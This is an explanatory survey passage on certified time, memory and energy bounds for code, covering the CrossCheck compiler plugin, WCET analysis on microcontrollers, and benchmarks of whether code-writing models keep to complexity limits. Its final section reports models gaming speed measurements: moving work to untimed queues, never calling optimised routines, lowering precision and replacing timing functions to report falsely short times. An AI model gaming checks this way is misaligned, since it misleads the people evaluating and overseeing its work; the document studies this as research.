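Finding invariants and ranking functions requires a search with a large solver, which may contain errors. In proof-carrying code, as Necula and Lee used it in 1996, the code's producer does this search and puts the results in a certificate.

For the checksum's outer loop, a certificate contains the ranking function n − i, its limit of 128 at the start, the multiplier λ = 1 and the cost of 63 for the body. The checker then has four things to confirm:

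- Multiplying the loop test n − i − 1 ≥ 0 by 1 gives n − i ≥ 1.
- Replacing i with i + 1 lowers n − i by 1.
- When i is 0 and n is at most 128, n − i is at most 128.
- The claimed cost is at least 128 × (1 + 63) + 1.

These steps use only substitution, comparison of coefficients and whole-number arithmetic. If the solver makes a mistake, the numbers do not match and the checker rejects the certificate.

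### CrossCheck

CrossCheck, from November 2026, applies this to C and C++ as a plugin for the Clang compiler. A programmer marks a function as real-time and can state ranges for its parameters and a deadline in cost units. The plugin refuses to compile the function if it, or anything it calls, allocates memory, throws an exception, calls a function through a pointer, or contains a loop or recursion without a bound. The programmer can supply a loop bound, but the plugin lists it as an assumption and issues no certificate for a function that depends on it.

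The plugin is about 3,400 lines of C++ that nobody has verified. For non-recursive functions whose loops depend on simple integer arithmetic, it also produces a certificate for the checker that Dall'Olio proved correct in Lean. The proof guarantees the bound for the program in the certificate, which is the plugin's translation of the C or C++ source. The merge sort above is recursive, so its bound depends on the unverified plugin.

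CrossCheck can also account for interrupts, which are short routines that a device triggers during other work. Suppose a function needs 600 units, and an interrupt routine needs 50 and runs at most once every 200 units. In 600 units the routine can run three times, which raises the total to 750. In 750 units it can run four times, which raises the total to 800. It can still run only four times in 800 units, so 800 is enough. The minimum gap of 200 units is an assumption about the device.

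Both CrossCheck papers are single-author preprints. Anthropic's AI assistant Claude wrote the plugin, the checker program, their tests and much of the Lean development. It also ran the measurements and drafted the second paper. Dall'Olio states that he has read and verified the text and takes full responsibility for it. The authorship matters little for the Lean proofs, because Lean checks each one. It matters more for the measurements, although the scripts are public.

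### How much code CrossCheck can bound

The main test uses TACLeBench, a collection of programs for worst-case timing research in which annotations give each loop's maximum number of iterations. Dall'Olio ran the plugin on several kinds of code without adding annotations by hand. In the table, an entry function is the function that starts a program's main task.

| Code | Loops with a bound | Functions with a bound | Functions with a certificate | Entry functions with a bound |
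|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 small TACLeBench programs | 142 of 220 | 165 of 267 | 161 | 12 of 29 |
| 25 larger TACLeBench programs | 330 of 572 | 263 | 231 | 4 of 25 |
| DEBIE, software for a satellite instrument | 30 of 76 | 111 of 187 | 110 | not reported |
| CMSIS-DSP, a signal-processing library from Arm, with assumed input ranges | 1,069 of 1,235 | 616 of 786 | not tried | not applicable |

The results in the column for entry functions are the most discouraging, because a single loop without a bound is enough to leave the whole program without a bound.

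The loop bounds for the TACLeBench programs use context, meaning the argument values a program passes to its functions. In the small programs, 131 of the 142 bounds equal the noted maximum. Without context, the plugin bounds 133 loops, and some of those bounds are much looser. The program `ludcmp` can handle up to 99 equations but only receives 5, so using context lowers its bound from 22,961,019 units to 4,903.

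For 87 of the 220 loops, the plugin finds no bound that holds for every call. They fall into three groups:

- In 55 loops, a variable in the test has no known range when the loop starts, for example because its value comes from memory.
- In 27 loops, the test does not depend on an integer that the plugin tracks. Of these, 17 count with a floating-point or volatile variable, and 10 depend on data, such as a loop that compares two strings.
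- In 5 loops, the ranges are known but the plugin finds no ranking function.

So missing information about inputs is a far more common obstacle than the search for a ranking function. Results for the CMSIS-DSP library confirm this. The plugin bounds only 161 functions when it analyses each file unmodified. The count rises to 616 when Dall'Olio assumes that every integer input without a stated range lies between 1 and 1,024, supplies related files, and assumes costs for two standard memory functions. A generator could supply such ranges as it writes the code.

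Supplying loop bounds by hand also helps but carries some risk. Dall'Olio copied 84 noted maxima into the small programs as trusted annotations. This raised the number of programs with a bound for the complete program, including setup and result checks, from 10 to 23. Two of the copied values were one pass too low, so the new bound for one of those programs relied on a false assumption. A comparison with measured loop counts exposed the error.

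### Comparison with other analysers

KoAT2 and CoFloCo are research tools that express a program's cost as a formula in its inputs. Of the 267 functions in the small TACLeBench programs, CrossCheck finds a numeric bound for 165, CoFloCo for 128 and KoAT2 for 119. But most loops in TACLeBench have constant limits, which suits CrossCheck, and the translation needed for the other two tools discards values held in memory.

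The order is reversed on 553 C programs from the Termination and Complexity Competition, a benchmark for tools like KoAT2 and CoFloCo. CrossCheck certifies bounds that hold for all inputs on 147 programs, while KoAT2 bounds 288 and CoFloCo 264. At least one of those two tools bounds 305 programs, including all 147 that CrossCheck certifies. Dall'Olio sampled the programs CrossCheck misses and found counters that a loop resets, loops that change direction, and nested loops that share a counter. CrossCheck's advantage is therefore its certificates, not the number of programs it can bound. A stronger analyser could in principle supply certificates to the same checker.

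Infer, a tool that detects when a change increases code's cost, bounds the most TACLeBench functions, 190 of them with a numeric bound. However, it reports a constant cost for a recursive Fibonacci function whose cost grows exponentially, so its results are not always upper bounds, and counting the functions each tool can bound does not reveal such errors.

### Testing the bounds and the checker

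Dall'Olio ran the small TACLeBench programs with counters in their loops, and no CrossCheck bound was below a measured count. oRange, an established loop-bound tool, failed this test once, when it gave a bound of one pass for a loop that makes two. In a further test on randomly generated functions, none of the 863 loops that received a bound exceeded it in 1.23 million runs. The same assistant wrote the plugin and the program that generates these functions, so both could contain the same mistake about C.

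The Lean proof covers the checker's logic but not the code that reads a certificate from a file. To test that code, Dall'Olio changed one number at a time in certificates for 15 programs. The checker rejected 1,983 of the 2,029 altered versions. The bounds in the other 46 held on every test run, and some were just higher than necessary.

One error did produce a false certificate, because the plugin translated a C feature wrongly. C sets a static variable once, before the program starts, and keeps its value from one call to the next. The plugin treated it as if every call set it again. A function like this one shows the effect:

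```c
void replay(void) {
    static int used = 0;        /* C does this only once */
    used = used + 1;
    for (int i = 0; i < used; i++)
        send(i);
}
```

If `used` were reset to 0 at every call, the loop would make one pass each time, but it actually makes 500 passes on the 500th call. For a loop of this kind, the plugin issued a certificate with a bound, and the checker accepted it. The bound was correct for the program in the certificate, but that program differed from the C function. None of the tests caught this, and someone found it by reading the code.

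Dall'Olio has fixed the error, and CrossCheck has an optional check for similar ones. A second, much simpler translator describes the C function without using the analysis results, and the checker compares this description with the program in the certificate. The false certificate would have failed this comparison, because the second translator did not support static variables at the time. Of the 161 certificates for the small TACLeBench programs, 152 pass. The second translator is still part of the trusted base. So are certain assumptions, for example that no signed integer overflows and that no interrupt changes a variable the bound depends on.

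## How do counted steps become time, memory and energy on a real machine?

The checksum function in the previous section takes at most 8,196 units, but the time per unit varies. On the ESP32-C6, a cheap microcontroller that runs at 160 million clock cycles per second, an addition takes one cycle, a read from the main on-chip memory takes three and a division takes ten. If the next instruction is not in the cache, a small fast memory that holds copies of recently used code, the chip needs about 347 cycles to fetch it. Hölscher, Heider and Chen (2026), in *LLTA*, measured these times for an open-source tool that calculates bounds on worst-case execution time (WCET).

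Such a tool works in three stages:

- Flow analysis establishes which paths the program can take and how often each loop can run, with ranking functions or similar methods.
- A processor timing model gives the longest time for each basic block, which is a run of instructions that execution can enter only at the first and leave only at the last.
- A path search finds the slowest route through the blocks.

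### The slowest path through four blocks

Suppose a program handles up to ten sensor readings, counting down from n to 1, and compiles to four blocks:

- A takes 4 cycles. It loads reading n and tests whether n is a multiple of 5.
- B takes 30 cycles. It runs if n is a multiple of 5, and recalibrates the sensor.
- C takes 6 cycles. It runs for every other n, and scales the reading.
- D takes 3 cycles. It lowers n by one and jumps back to A if n is still above zero.

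Let a, b, c and d be the number of times blocks A, B, C and D run, and r the number of jumps from D back to A. Execution enters A once from outside and otherwise only by jumping back, so a = 1 + r. Every run of A leads to either B or C, and both lead to D, so a = b + c and d = b + c. Ten readings allow nine jumps back, so r ≤ 9.

The path search maximises 4a + 30b + 6c + 3d under these constraints. This is an integer linear program, meaning that the unknowns are whole numbers and the objective and constraints are linear. The solver finds a = b = d = 10 and c = 0, which gives 370 cycles. The loop rule from the previous section gives the same figure because it also counts the slower branch on every pass.

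But only two numbers from 1 to 10 are multiples of 5. If flow analysis establishes this, it can add the constraint b ≤ 2, and the maximum falls to 40 + 60 + 48 + 30 = 178 cycles, which is exactly the time the program takes when n starts at 10. Ten passes allow 1,024 sequences of B and C. The solver does not have to list them, so the method, which Li and Malik published in 1995, is called implicit path enumeration.

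### Why the analysis needs the finished binary

The instructions a processor runs depend on the compiler and linker as well as the source code. A compiler may unroll a loop, merge two functions or turn one line into a library call. The ESP32-C6 has no floating-point hardware, so even comparing two floating-point numbers requires a library call. The linker, which joins the compiled code to its libraries, then sets the final address of every instruction and may replace some instructions with shorter ones. These addresses affect execution time because they determine which instructions share a cache line. Sewell, Kam and Heiser state in *High-Assurance Timing Analysis for a High-Assurance Real-Time OS* that a sound analysis of worst-case execution time (WCET) has to work on the executable binary.

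The same code change can lower a program's WCET on one processor and raise it on another. In an example from Rapita Systems, a company that sells timing tools, a programmer unrolled a loop and reduced the number of shift operations. The WCET fell from 272 to 151 clock ticks on the MPC555, but rose from 1,140 to 1,180 on the HC12 because that chip can shift a number by only one bit at a time.

Loop bounds are harder to find in a binary, which lacks much of the information in the source. In *High level compiler support for timing analysis*, Prantl (2010) let programmers write timing annotations in the source code instead of the machine code, and used static analysis to reduce the number they had to write. Someone still has to match each source loop to the right loop in the binary. Dall'Olio's plugin can export its loop bounds to aiT, an industrial WCET analyser, which identifies loops by number.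 The numbers match only if the compiler has not reordered, unrolled or inlined any loops, and the user has to check this. Sewell, Kam and Heiser give a stronger guarantee for the operating-system kernel seL4. They use a framework that proves the binary matches its C source, so facts about the C code can be used to prove loop bounds for the binary.

Dall'Olio also reports certified cycle and stack bounds for machine code on the Cortex-M0, a simple Arm processor. He says he compared them with emulated runs and with OTAWA, another WCET tool, but the figures are to appear in a third CrossCheck paper, which he listed as in preparation in November 2026. Until then, nobody else can judge how tight the bounds are or how many programs they cover.

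### Caches, pipelines and timing anomalies

A timing model for a processor with a cache has to predict which instructions the cache will hold. It usually can't do this exactly, so a *must-analysis* calculates, for each point in the program, which lines are in the cache on every execution that reaches it. LLTA counts a fetch as fast only if this analysis proves that the line is present, and otherwise adds the full delay of a miss. For example, the code of a 100-pass loop might fit in one cache line. The line may be absent on the first pass, so an analysis that treats all passes alike has to allow for a miss on each one, which adds 34,700 cycles on the ESP32-C6. Treating the first pass separately reduces this to 347 cycles, provided nothing evicts the line afterwards.

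Most processors also have a pipeline, which starts an instruction before earlier ones have finished. An instruction that needs an unfinished result has to wait, so the time for a block depends partly on what ran before it. On some processors, assuming the slowest case for each unknown gives a bound that is too low. Wilhelm and colleagues describe this effect, called a timing anomaly, on the Motorola ColdFire 5307, which predicts which way a branch will go and fetches instructions from that side in advance. If an instruction before the branch is already in the cache, the processor has time to fetch from the wrong side, which pushes useful instructions out of the cache. A cache miss delays the processor long enough to prevent this, and the whole program finishes sooner. An analysis that assumed a miss would therefore underestimate the total time. On such a processor, the analysis has to follow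 both cases.

*WCET Analysis of HLS-Generated Processors Using Abstract Interpretation* (Feuilletin, Leothaud and colleagues, 2026) automatically derives timing models for processors built by high-level synthesis, in which a tool generates the hardware from a description in a language such as C. Experts normally write these models by hand from the processor's documentation, which is slow and error-prone. The synthesis tool already has a precise description of every situation in which the processor must wait, and the timing model is derived directly from that description.

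In one example, an instruction waits two cycles if it reads the result of the instruction just before it, and one cycle if it reads the result of the instruction before that. At the start of a block the previous instructions are unknown, so the analysis follows three cases, with waits of zero, one and two cycles. It then merges cases that have become identical, which reduced the average number of cases per instruction from 2.62 to 1.6. On 21 benchmark programs, the analysis gave the same bounds as a handwritten model, and these were on average 3.6% lower than those from an earlier automatic method that assumed the longest wait for every instruction. It took an average of 13 seconds per program, 94 times as long as the handwritten model. The processor was a simple five-stage RISC-V core without a cache, and it is not yet clear whether the method will work for more complex designs.

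Learning a timing model from measurements would be easier, but Feuilletin and colleagues note that such models give no formal guarantee. Commercial tools also differ in whether they guarantee their bounds. According to *FreeSBee* (2026), aiT calculates safe upper bounds and needs a detailed model of the specific processor, whereas the related tool TimingProfiler uses a generic model that the user can adjust. TimingProfiler's figures are therefore estimates, however thoroughly it searches the program's paths.

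### LLTA on two microcontrollers

Hölscher and colleagues avoid most of these difficulties by choosing simple chips. LLTA supports the ESP32-C6 and the MSP430FR5994, and models their caches but no pipeline. The MSP430 executes one instruction at a time, and every documented cycle count that they tested was correct. For the ESP32-C6, they measured each instruction on the device, used the longest time when it varied, and rounded it up. They don't claim that either model is correct. If a value in the table is too low, LLTA gives no warning, and every bound that uses it may be too low.

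Loop bounds come from the compiler for simple counted loops and from the programmer's annotations for the rest. LLTA marks a bound as unsound if it can calculate a figure but can't guarantee it. This happens, for example, in these cases:

- LLTA cannot match part of a function to the binary.
- The linker has redirected a call to code other than the code that LLTA analysed.
- The program calls a library routine that exists only in the binary and contains a loop, since machine code carries no loop bound.

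If the program's flow has no bound at all, LLTA reports that it has calculated none.

The team tested LLTA on 37 benchmark programs. On the ESP32-C6, it gave a bound without a warning for 36 of them, and none of these bounds was below the measured time. The median bound was a little over twice the measurement. On the MSP430, LLTA gave 32 bounds and marked eight as unsound because the programs used library routines that it could not analyse on that chip. Five of those eight were too low. The table gives some results in clock cycles.

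| Program | ESP32-C6 measured | ESP32-C6 bound | MSP430 measured | MSP430 bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `jfdctint` (image compression) | 2,288 | 2,590 | 11,263 | 84,380 |
| `crc` (checksum) | 28,280 | 61,521 | 39,775 | 100,588 |
| `bsort100` (bubble sort) | 83,272 | 256,785 | 156,119 | 326,359 |
| `qsort-exam` (quicksort) | 3,232 | 1,185,475 | 67,407 | 1,022,962, marked unsound |
| `select` (finds the k-th smallest number) | 2,433 | 596,399 | 944,943,400 | 527,119, marked unsound |

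For `select` on the MSP430, the measured time was about 1,800 times the reported bound, so a checker has to treat a bound marked unsound as no bound. The large gap for quicksort on the ESP32-C6 is harder to interpret because each benchmark ran on a single built-in input. Quicksort is much slower on some inputs than on others, so part of the gap may reflect a real worst case that the test did not reach.

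### Interrupts and other cores

The interrupt calculation in the previous section follows a general rule. If a task needs C units of time without interruptions, and an interrupt handler needs c units and starts at most once every T units, the task finishes within R units for any R that satisfies

C + c·⌈R/T⌉ ≤ R

where ⌈R/T⌉ is R/T rounded up. With several handlers, each adds its own term. The smallest R comes from starting with R = C and recalculating the left side until it stops changing. For a task of 100 units and a handler of 10 units that starts at most once every 50:

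1. In 100 units the handler can start twice, which gives 100 + 2 × 10 = 120.
2. In 120 units it can start three times, which gives 130.
3. In 130 units it can still start only three times, so the answer is 130.

Dall'Olio proved this rule in Lean. The task must finish within 130 units because the processor stays busy until it does, and the handler can use at most 30 of those units, which leaves the 100 the task needs. If a handler needs 50 units every 50 units, no R satisfies the inequality, and the task may never finish.

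The proof assumes that no interrupt is waiting when the task starts. If other code had switched interrupts off and one interrupt had already been waiting for 25 units, the handler could run at the start and again at 25, 75 and 125, and the task would need 140 units. The classical analysis covers this case by starting from the beginning of the busy period, but Dall'Olio's proof does not. C must also include the time the task spends reloading cache lines that the handler evicts, and c must include the time to enter and leave the handler.

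Other cores can delay a task at any moment by evicting its data from a shared cache or making it wait for a shared memory connection. A bound that assumes the task has the memory to itself can therefore be too low. Without such interference, independent tasks on p cores finish within W/p + S if each task in turn goes to the least busy core, where W is the total work and S is the length of the longest task. This rule comes from Ronald Graham. For tasks of 30, 20, 20 and 10 units on two cores, the bound is 80/2 + 30 = 70. Dall'Olio's version of the rule requires that the tasks share no variables, locks or caches, which rules out many multicore processors.

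### Stack and heap

Memory is easier to bound than time, because its use does not depend on how fast the processor runs. The stack holds the local data of every function that has started but not yet returned. Functions that run one after the other reuse the same space, so the analysis takes a maximum over calls instead of a sum. Suppose `main` by itself needs 40 bytes. It calls `read`, which needs 60 bytes, when the stack is 32 bytes deep. It calls `send`, which needs 90 bytes, when the stack is 24 bytes deep. The whole program needs max(40, 32 + 60, 24 + 90) = 114 bytes, which is less than the sum of 40 + 60 + 90 = 190 bytes.

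The stack space a recursive function needs depends on the maximum depth of its calls, not their total number. The merge sort of 256 elements in the previous section makes up to 511 calls, but with even splits no more than nine are active at once. If each call uses at most 48 bytes of stack, including the functions it calls to merge, the sort needs at most 9 × 48 = 432 bytes. The analyser must get these sizes from the binary, because the compiler decides which variables go on the stack. If interrupt handlers use the same stack, the bound must include the space they need. The analyser may be unable to compute a bound if the program makes a call through a pointer whose possible targets are unknown.

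The heap holds memory that a program requests while it runs. An analyser can count each requested byte as one unit and bound the total with the methods of the previous section. The resulting bound is safe but often far too high. A loop that requests, uses and returns 1,000 bytes on each of 1,000 passes gets a bound of a million bytes, although it never holds more than 1,000 at once. A tighter bound needs an analysis that also subtracts returned memory. Even a tighter bound doesn't guarantee that a request will succeed, because the free memory may be split into pieces that are each too small. CrossCheck avoids this problem by banning memory allocation.

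The linker computes the exact size of data that a program keeps for its whole run, so bounding this memory needs no special tool. Four of LLTA's test programs exceeded the 4 kilobytes that LLTA's instruction format can address on the MSP430, and failed at linking.

### Energy

Energy is power multiplied by time, or added up over time if the power varies. Morse, Kerrison and Eder (2016), in *On the limitations of analysing worst-case dynamic energy of processing*, divide a processor's power into two parts. Static power flows whenever the chip is on, and depends on voltage and temperature. Dynamic power comes from circuits that switch between 0 and 1, and equals

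α·C·V²·f

Here α is the share of the circuit that switches, C its electrical capacitance, V the voltage and f the clock frequency. Raising the voltage by 10% therefore increases dynamic power by 21%.

α is hard to bound because it depends on the data. Adding two numbers may flip a few bits or nearly all of them, even if it always takes one cycle. On the XMOS Xcore, a simple processor without a cache, Morse and colleagues attribute about half of the dynamic power to this effect. An analyser could assume that every instruction receives the data that uses the most energy, but this may overestimate the total, because the value that maximises one instruction's energy may prevent the next from reaching its maximum. Morse and colleagues prove that finding the exact worst case is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can do it efficiently for every program. They also prove that no efficient method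 can guarantee an approximation that is both safe and close. Nor can an analyser consider only the slowest path, because a faster one may use more energy.

Most energy tools give estimates. They use measurements to estimate the energy each instruction uses, then combine these figures with static analysis. *Static analysis of energy consumption for LLVM IR programs* (2014) reports errors typically below 10% on an XMOS processor (mean 3.4%) and below 20% on an Arm Cortex-M (mean 9.9%). *ENTRA* (2016), an overview of a research project on the energy use of software, attributes the accuracy of its XMOS model to the processor's predictable timing and lack of a cache. These estimates help a developer compare two versions of a program, but an estimate of 95 millijoules with an error of 10% does not show that a program stays below 100 millijoules. Morse and colleagues point out that a model based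 on average data can't give a safe bound, because some data will need more energy than the average.

A safe energy bound is still possible if it can be loose. Suppose a chip draws at most 50 milliwatts within a stated range of temperature and voltage, whatever code it runs. A program with a time bound of 2 milliseconds then uses at most 100 microjoules. This method needs a sound time bound and a reliable figure for the chip's maximum power. In a delivery robot, the processor probably uses a small part of the total energy, because the motors draw far more power.

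### Which bounds are available on which hardware

| Hardware | Time | Stack | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip that runs one instruction at a time, such as the MSP430 | Sound if the documented cycle counts and the cache model are right | Sound | Loose bound from maximum power |
| Simple core with a predictable pipeline or cache, such as the ESP32-C6 | Sound if the measured or generated timing model is right | Sound | Loose bound from maximum power |
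| Single core with speculation or out-of-order execution | Only with a detailed model of that processor | Sound | Loose, if a sound time bound exists |
| Several cores that share caches or memory | Only if interference from the other cores also has a bound | Sound for each task | Loose, if a sound time bound exists |

The stack bounds assume a known binary, bounded recursion and identifiable call targets. Heap bounds depend much more on the program and its memory allocator than on the processor.

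Much generated code is Python for laptops and servers, where none of these methods works well. An analyser would have to model the Python interpreter and its memory management, as well as hardware that usually has several cores with speculation and shared caches. A checker can still bound the number of loop passes, but that bound cannot be converted into a guaranteed number of seconds. If a customer needs a time guarantee before the program runs, the generator has to write in a language like C for a processor that someone has already modelled.

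## Do code-writing models keep to a stated bound, and can generation enforce it?

Code-writing models often miss a stated limit even when their programs give the right answers. *BigO(Bench)* (Chambon, Roziere and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 14 models, with the limit given as a rate of growth rather than a number of seconds. A program runs in O(n²) time if, for large enough inputs of size n, its time is at most some fixed multiple of n². Each task combined a programming-contest problem with a complexity class, such as O(n) or O(n log n), that at least one human solution had reached. The model had to write a Python program that passed all the tests and belonged to the requested class. The table gives some results for time, as percentages for a single attempt.

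| Model | Correct program, no class requested | Correct program in the requested class | Same, fastest class only | Same, every class of the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron-Ultra 253B | 80.0 | 33.5 | 51.8 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B | 70.1 | 29.2 | 46.5 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 70.0 | 29.1 | 43.5 | 6.5 |
| GPT-4o | 51.0 | 20.6 | 30.2 | 4.3 |

The last column contains the benchmark's headline score, but it is a poor measure of whether programs stay within an upper limit. A model that answers a request for O(n²) with an O(n) program fails the task, even though the program is within that limit. Chambon and colleagues found that reasoning models often failed by returning the fastest solution when the task called for a slower one. The column for the fastest class is more relevant here. Nemotron-Ultra wrote a correct program 80% of the time, but one in the fastest class only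 about half the time. For memory, the figures were 77.7% and 45.3%.

Chambon and colleagues' tool determines a program's complexity class by running it on larger and larger inputs, recording the time and memory used, and finding the class whose curve fits best. The result matched a human reviewer's label for 84% of sampled time classes and 82% of sampled memory classes. The fit is evidence of how the program's time and memory use grow, but not proof, because the tool may never generate the inputs on which the program runs slowest. Even a correct class doesn't set a limit in seconds or bytes, because an O(n) program may take a microsecond or a minute per item.

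### Newer models and benchmarks of speed

*AlgoBench* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 52 contest problems, each altered so that the known solution no longer worked. For example, a change might raise the largest input from 2,000 items to 200,000, making a quadratic program too slow. The verifier inspects the program's loops, checks for the expected algorithm and times the program at four input sizes. GPT-5.4 solved 66.7% of the problems within five attempts and met the target growth in running time on 54.1%. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 80.0% and met the target on 60.9%. These figures are rough. Only correct programs can meet the target, but Opus's 60.9% exceeds its 56.5% success rate on single attempts, so the two percentages must describe different sets of programs.

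The newest models do well when benchmarks measure speed directly. *PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) compared the running time, peak memory and energy use of programs that 13 models wrote in seven languages. GPT-6 Astra solved 99.7% of the tasks, which were drawn from 99 LeetCode problems, and the other models' correct programs took on average 1.1 to 1.6 times as long to run as its own.

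But every program in PerfArena runs on a fixed workload, so the results describe its resource use only on those inputs. A quicksort that always splits the list at its first element needs about 11,000 comparisons, on average, to sort 1,000 different numbers in random order, but 499,500 if they are already in order. A benchmark with only shuffled lists would not reveal this. Some benchmarks may not even measure typical speed well. *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (2026) argues that if a benchmark shows no reliable difference between its own standard and optimised solutions, it may also miss real improvements in a model's code.

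### Asking for a bound in the prompt

Stating the limit in the prompt helps a little but doesn't guarantee that the program will keep to it. Chambon and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B the same problems with and without the requested complexity class. Including the class raised the model's score for producing every time class of a problem from 0.9% to 3.1%, and the corresponding score for memory from 1.3% to 1.8%. When the prompt also told models to make the code as fast as possible within the requested class, their scores for time fell by an average of 12%.

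### Restricting each token

A language model writes one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the decoder picks one at random according to those probabilities. In constrained decoding, the decoder also checks whether any valid program begins with the text so far plus the chosen token. If none does, it sets that token's probability to zero and picks again. Any program the model finishes is therefore valid.

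*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to enforce the type rules of a large part of TypeScript. In one example, the model has written `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number but `parseInt` needs text. The decoder rejects `, 10)` and permits `.toString()`, which converts the number to text. The method more than halved compilation errors when models wrote new programs or translated existing ones. The type rules don't bound a program's resource use, because a well-typed TypeScript program can still run forever.

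To enforce bounds, the decoder must be restricted to a smaller language. A grammar could leave out `while` loops and function definitions, and permit only loops with a fixed number of passes, such as `for i in range(1000)`. Without recursion or unbounded loops, every program ends if the permitted library functions do, though as in any total language it may still run for a long time. The bound calculated from the loop counts may also be far too high, because a grammar cannot determine whether a loop written for 1,000 passes always exits after the third.

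A more capable decoder could apply the cost rules for sequences, branches and loops while the model writes, and reject any token that makes it impossible to finish within the budget. *AGDecode* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) already does much of what this requires. It attaches computed facts to the parts of an unfinished program and uses a solver to check whether any completion can satisfy a given condition. Its tests on C programs covered null pointers, division by zero and uninitialised variables, but not resource use. When the solver cannot decide, the system can reject the token, which may exclude good programs, or let the model continue, which gives no guarantee until a later check succeeds.

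*Synthesis with Asymptotic Resource Bounds* (2021) describes a program synthesizer that enforces a resource bound during generation without using a language model. It puts the bound into a program's type and uses those types to search for programs that meet the requested growth rate.

A decoder that enforces a budget could still leave a model unable to finish its task. If the model uses 900 of its 1,000 units on the first half, the decoder will permit only endings that fit the remaining 100, even if none of them completes the task. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, found that type checks can do similar damage. Mündler and colleagues had reported slightly more working programs with their type checks than without, but Biagiola and colleagues retested the checks on the same six models and found fewer in almost every setting. Qwen-2.5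 32B, for example, solved 82.3% of one set of problems without the checks and 72.3% with them.

Biagiola and colleagues attribute the loss to incompleteness, meaning that the decoder rejected some valid programs, such as ones that use a function before defining it. This pushed the model towards text it would rarely write, and it often ran out of time or tokens before finishing. In further tests with syntax rules, a complete check increased the number of working programs by 2.5% for a 32-billion-parameter model and by up to 54% for a 2-billion-parameter model. With an incomplete check, models produced up to 97% fewer working programs than with the complete one.

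This is a serious problem for resource bounds, because any sound analysis that always gives an answer for an ordinary programming language must reject some programs that meet the bound. The check can be complete for a small language of counted loops, but the model may have seen very little code in that language. Extra training on code that follows the rules may help. In Biagiola and colleagues' tests, it reduced timeouts by 53–73%, and after this training constrained decoding did as well as unconstrained decoding in some cases.

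Constrained decoding also needs access to the model's token probabilities, which vendors of closed models generally don't provide. Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Compilation*, avoid needing these probabilities by checking unfinished Rust code with the ordinary compiler. Their tool closes any open brackets, fills gaps with placeholders that fit any type, and compiles the result. If the compiler finds an error, the model receives the error message and can revise its code. For most of the models and tasks they tested, this produced fewer compilation errors and more correct programs than checking only the finished file.

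Loop bounds are harder to check this early. If the model has written `while i != n:` and half of the loop body, the next line might be `i = i + 1`. A check that never rejects partial code that could still meet the bound has to wait until the loop is fully written.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

It is simpler to let the model write a complete program, run the checker, and try again if the checker rejects it. If each attempt has a 30% chance of acceptance, the mean number of attempts is 1/0.3, or 3.3. With a limit of ten attempts, 0.7<sup>10</sup>, or 2.8%, of tasks remain unsolved.

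That calculation assumes that every task is equally hard. If the chance were instead 55% for half of the tasks and 5% for the other half, the average would still be 30%, but 30% of the tasks would remain unsolved after ten attempts, almost all of them hard ones. The results from BigO(Bench) are much closer to this second case. Nemotron-Ultra met the requested time class on 33.5% of single attempts. If all tasks were equally hard, ten attempts would succeed on 98% of them, but they succeeded on only 54.9%.

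Repeated attempts are more dangerous if the checker makes mistakes. Suppose that on each attempt the checker has a 5% chance of rightly accepting a program and a 1% chance of wrongly accepting one that breaks its bound, and otherwise rejects the program. The first acceptance comes after about 17 attempts on average, and one in six accepted programs breaks its bound. More attempts produce more accepted programs but don't improve this ratio. If no program can meet the bound, every acceptance is an error, and at the same 1% error rate, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

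*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) makes this argument about unit tests and language models used as judges, and exempts proof checkers because they don't accept false proofs. A sound bound checker is exempt for the same reason, if its assumptions hold and its code is correct. But developers usually rely on tests to check that the program's answers are correct, so after many attempts, the accepted program may keep its bound and still give wrong answers on inputs the tests missed.

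A checker's error rate measured on one generator may not hold for the next. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that wrong outputs from stronger generators pass fixed checks more often, and recommends measuring the checker's error rate again whenever the generator changes. A vote among several language-model judges can make wrong acceptances more likely if the judges miss the same errors.

### Returning the analyser's message

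The generator can use the reason for a rejection to revise its program instead of starting again. *SwiftSolve* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach. One model plans an algorithm, another writes it in C++, and a profiler runs the program at several input sizes. The system then estimates the growth rate. For example, if doubling the input quadruples the time, growth is roughly quadratic. If the program grows too fast, the system asks for a new plan or a change to the code. It succeeded in 73.1% of runs, more than Claude Opus 4 achieved alone. The profiler only measures test runs, so success doesn't establish a bound.

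A static analyser's message can identify the missing fact, which for CrossCheck was most often the range of some variable. A generator could supply a missing range by making the function reject any list of more than 1,000 items. This would bound a loop over the list, but a customer with 1,001 items would get an error. The specification therefore has to state the permitted inputs and the required results before repair begins.

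Repair doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the final program has to pass the same checker as the first. This also holds when a generator revises a rejected eBPF program or a failed proof.

### Training on the checker's verdict

Developers can also use the checker's results to train the generator. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several programs for each task, a checker scores them, and training makes programs like the high-scoring ones more likely. If this raised the acceptance rate from 30% to 90%, the mean number of attempts would fall from 3.3 to 1.1. The checker still has to run on each program, because training doesn't guarantee that the model will keep to the bound.

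Training can also amplify a checker's mistakes, because a wrongly accepted program gets the same reward as a good one. For example, a checker might rightly accept 5% of attempts and wrongly accept another 1%. If the wrongly accepted programs are easier to learn, training might raise both rates to 30%. The rise in acceptance from 6% to 60% would look like progress, but half of the accepted programs would break their bounds, up from one in six.

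There is good evidence that models learn to exploit flawed measurements of speed. In *CUDA-L1* (2025), developers trained a model to write fast code for graphics processors. The benchmark timed only the work in the main queue, and the model learned to move work to other queues. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six kinds of trick from similar training, including defining an optimised routine but never calling it.

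Agents also do this when they are only solving a benchmark. In *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), automatic checks flagged 14.5% of submissions as exploits. The most common exploit was computing at lower precision than the task required. In 3.3% of submissions, the code replaced functions the benchmark used for timing so that they reported falsely short times.

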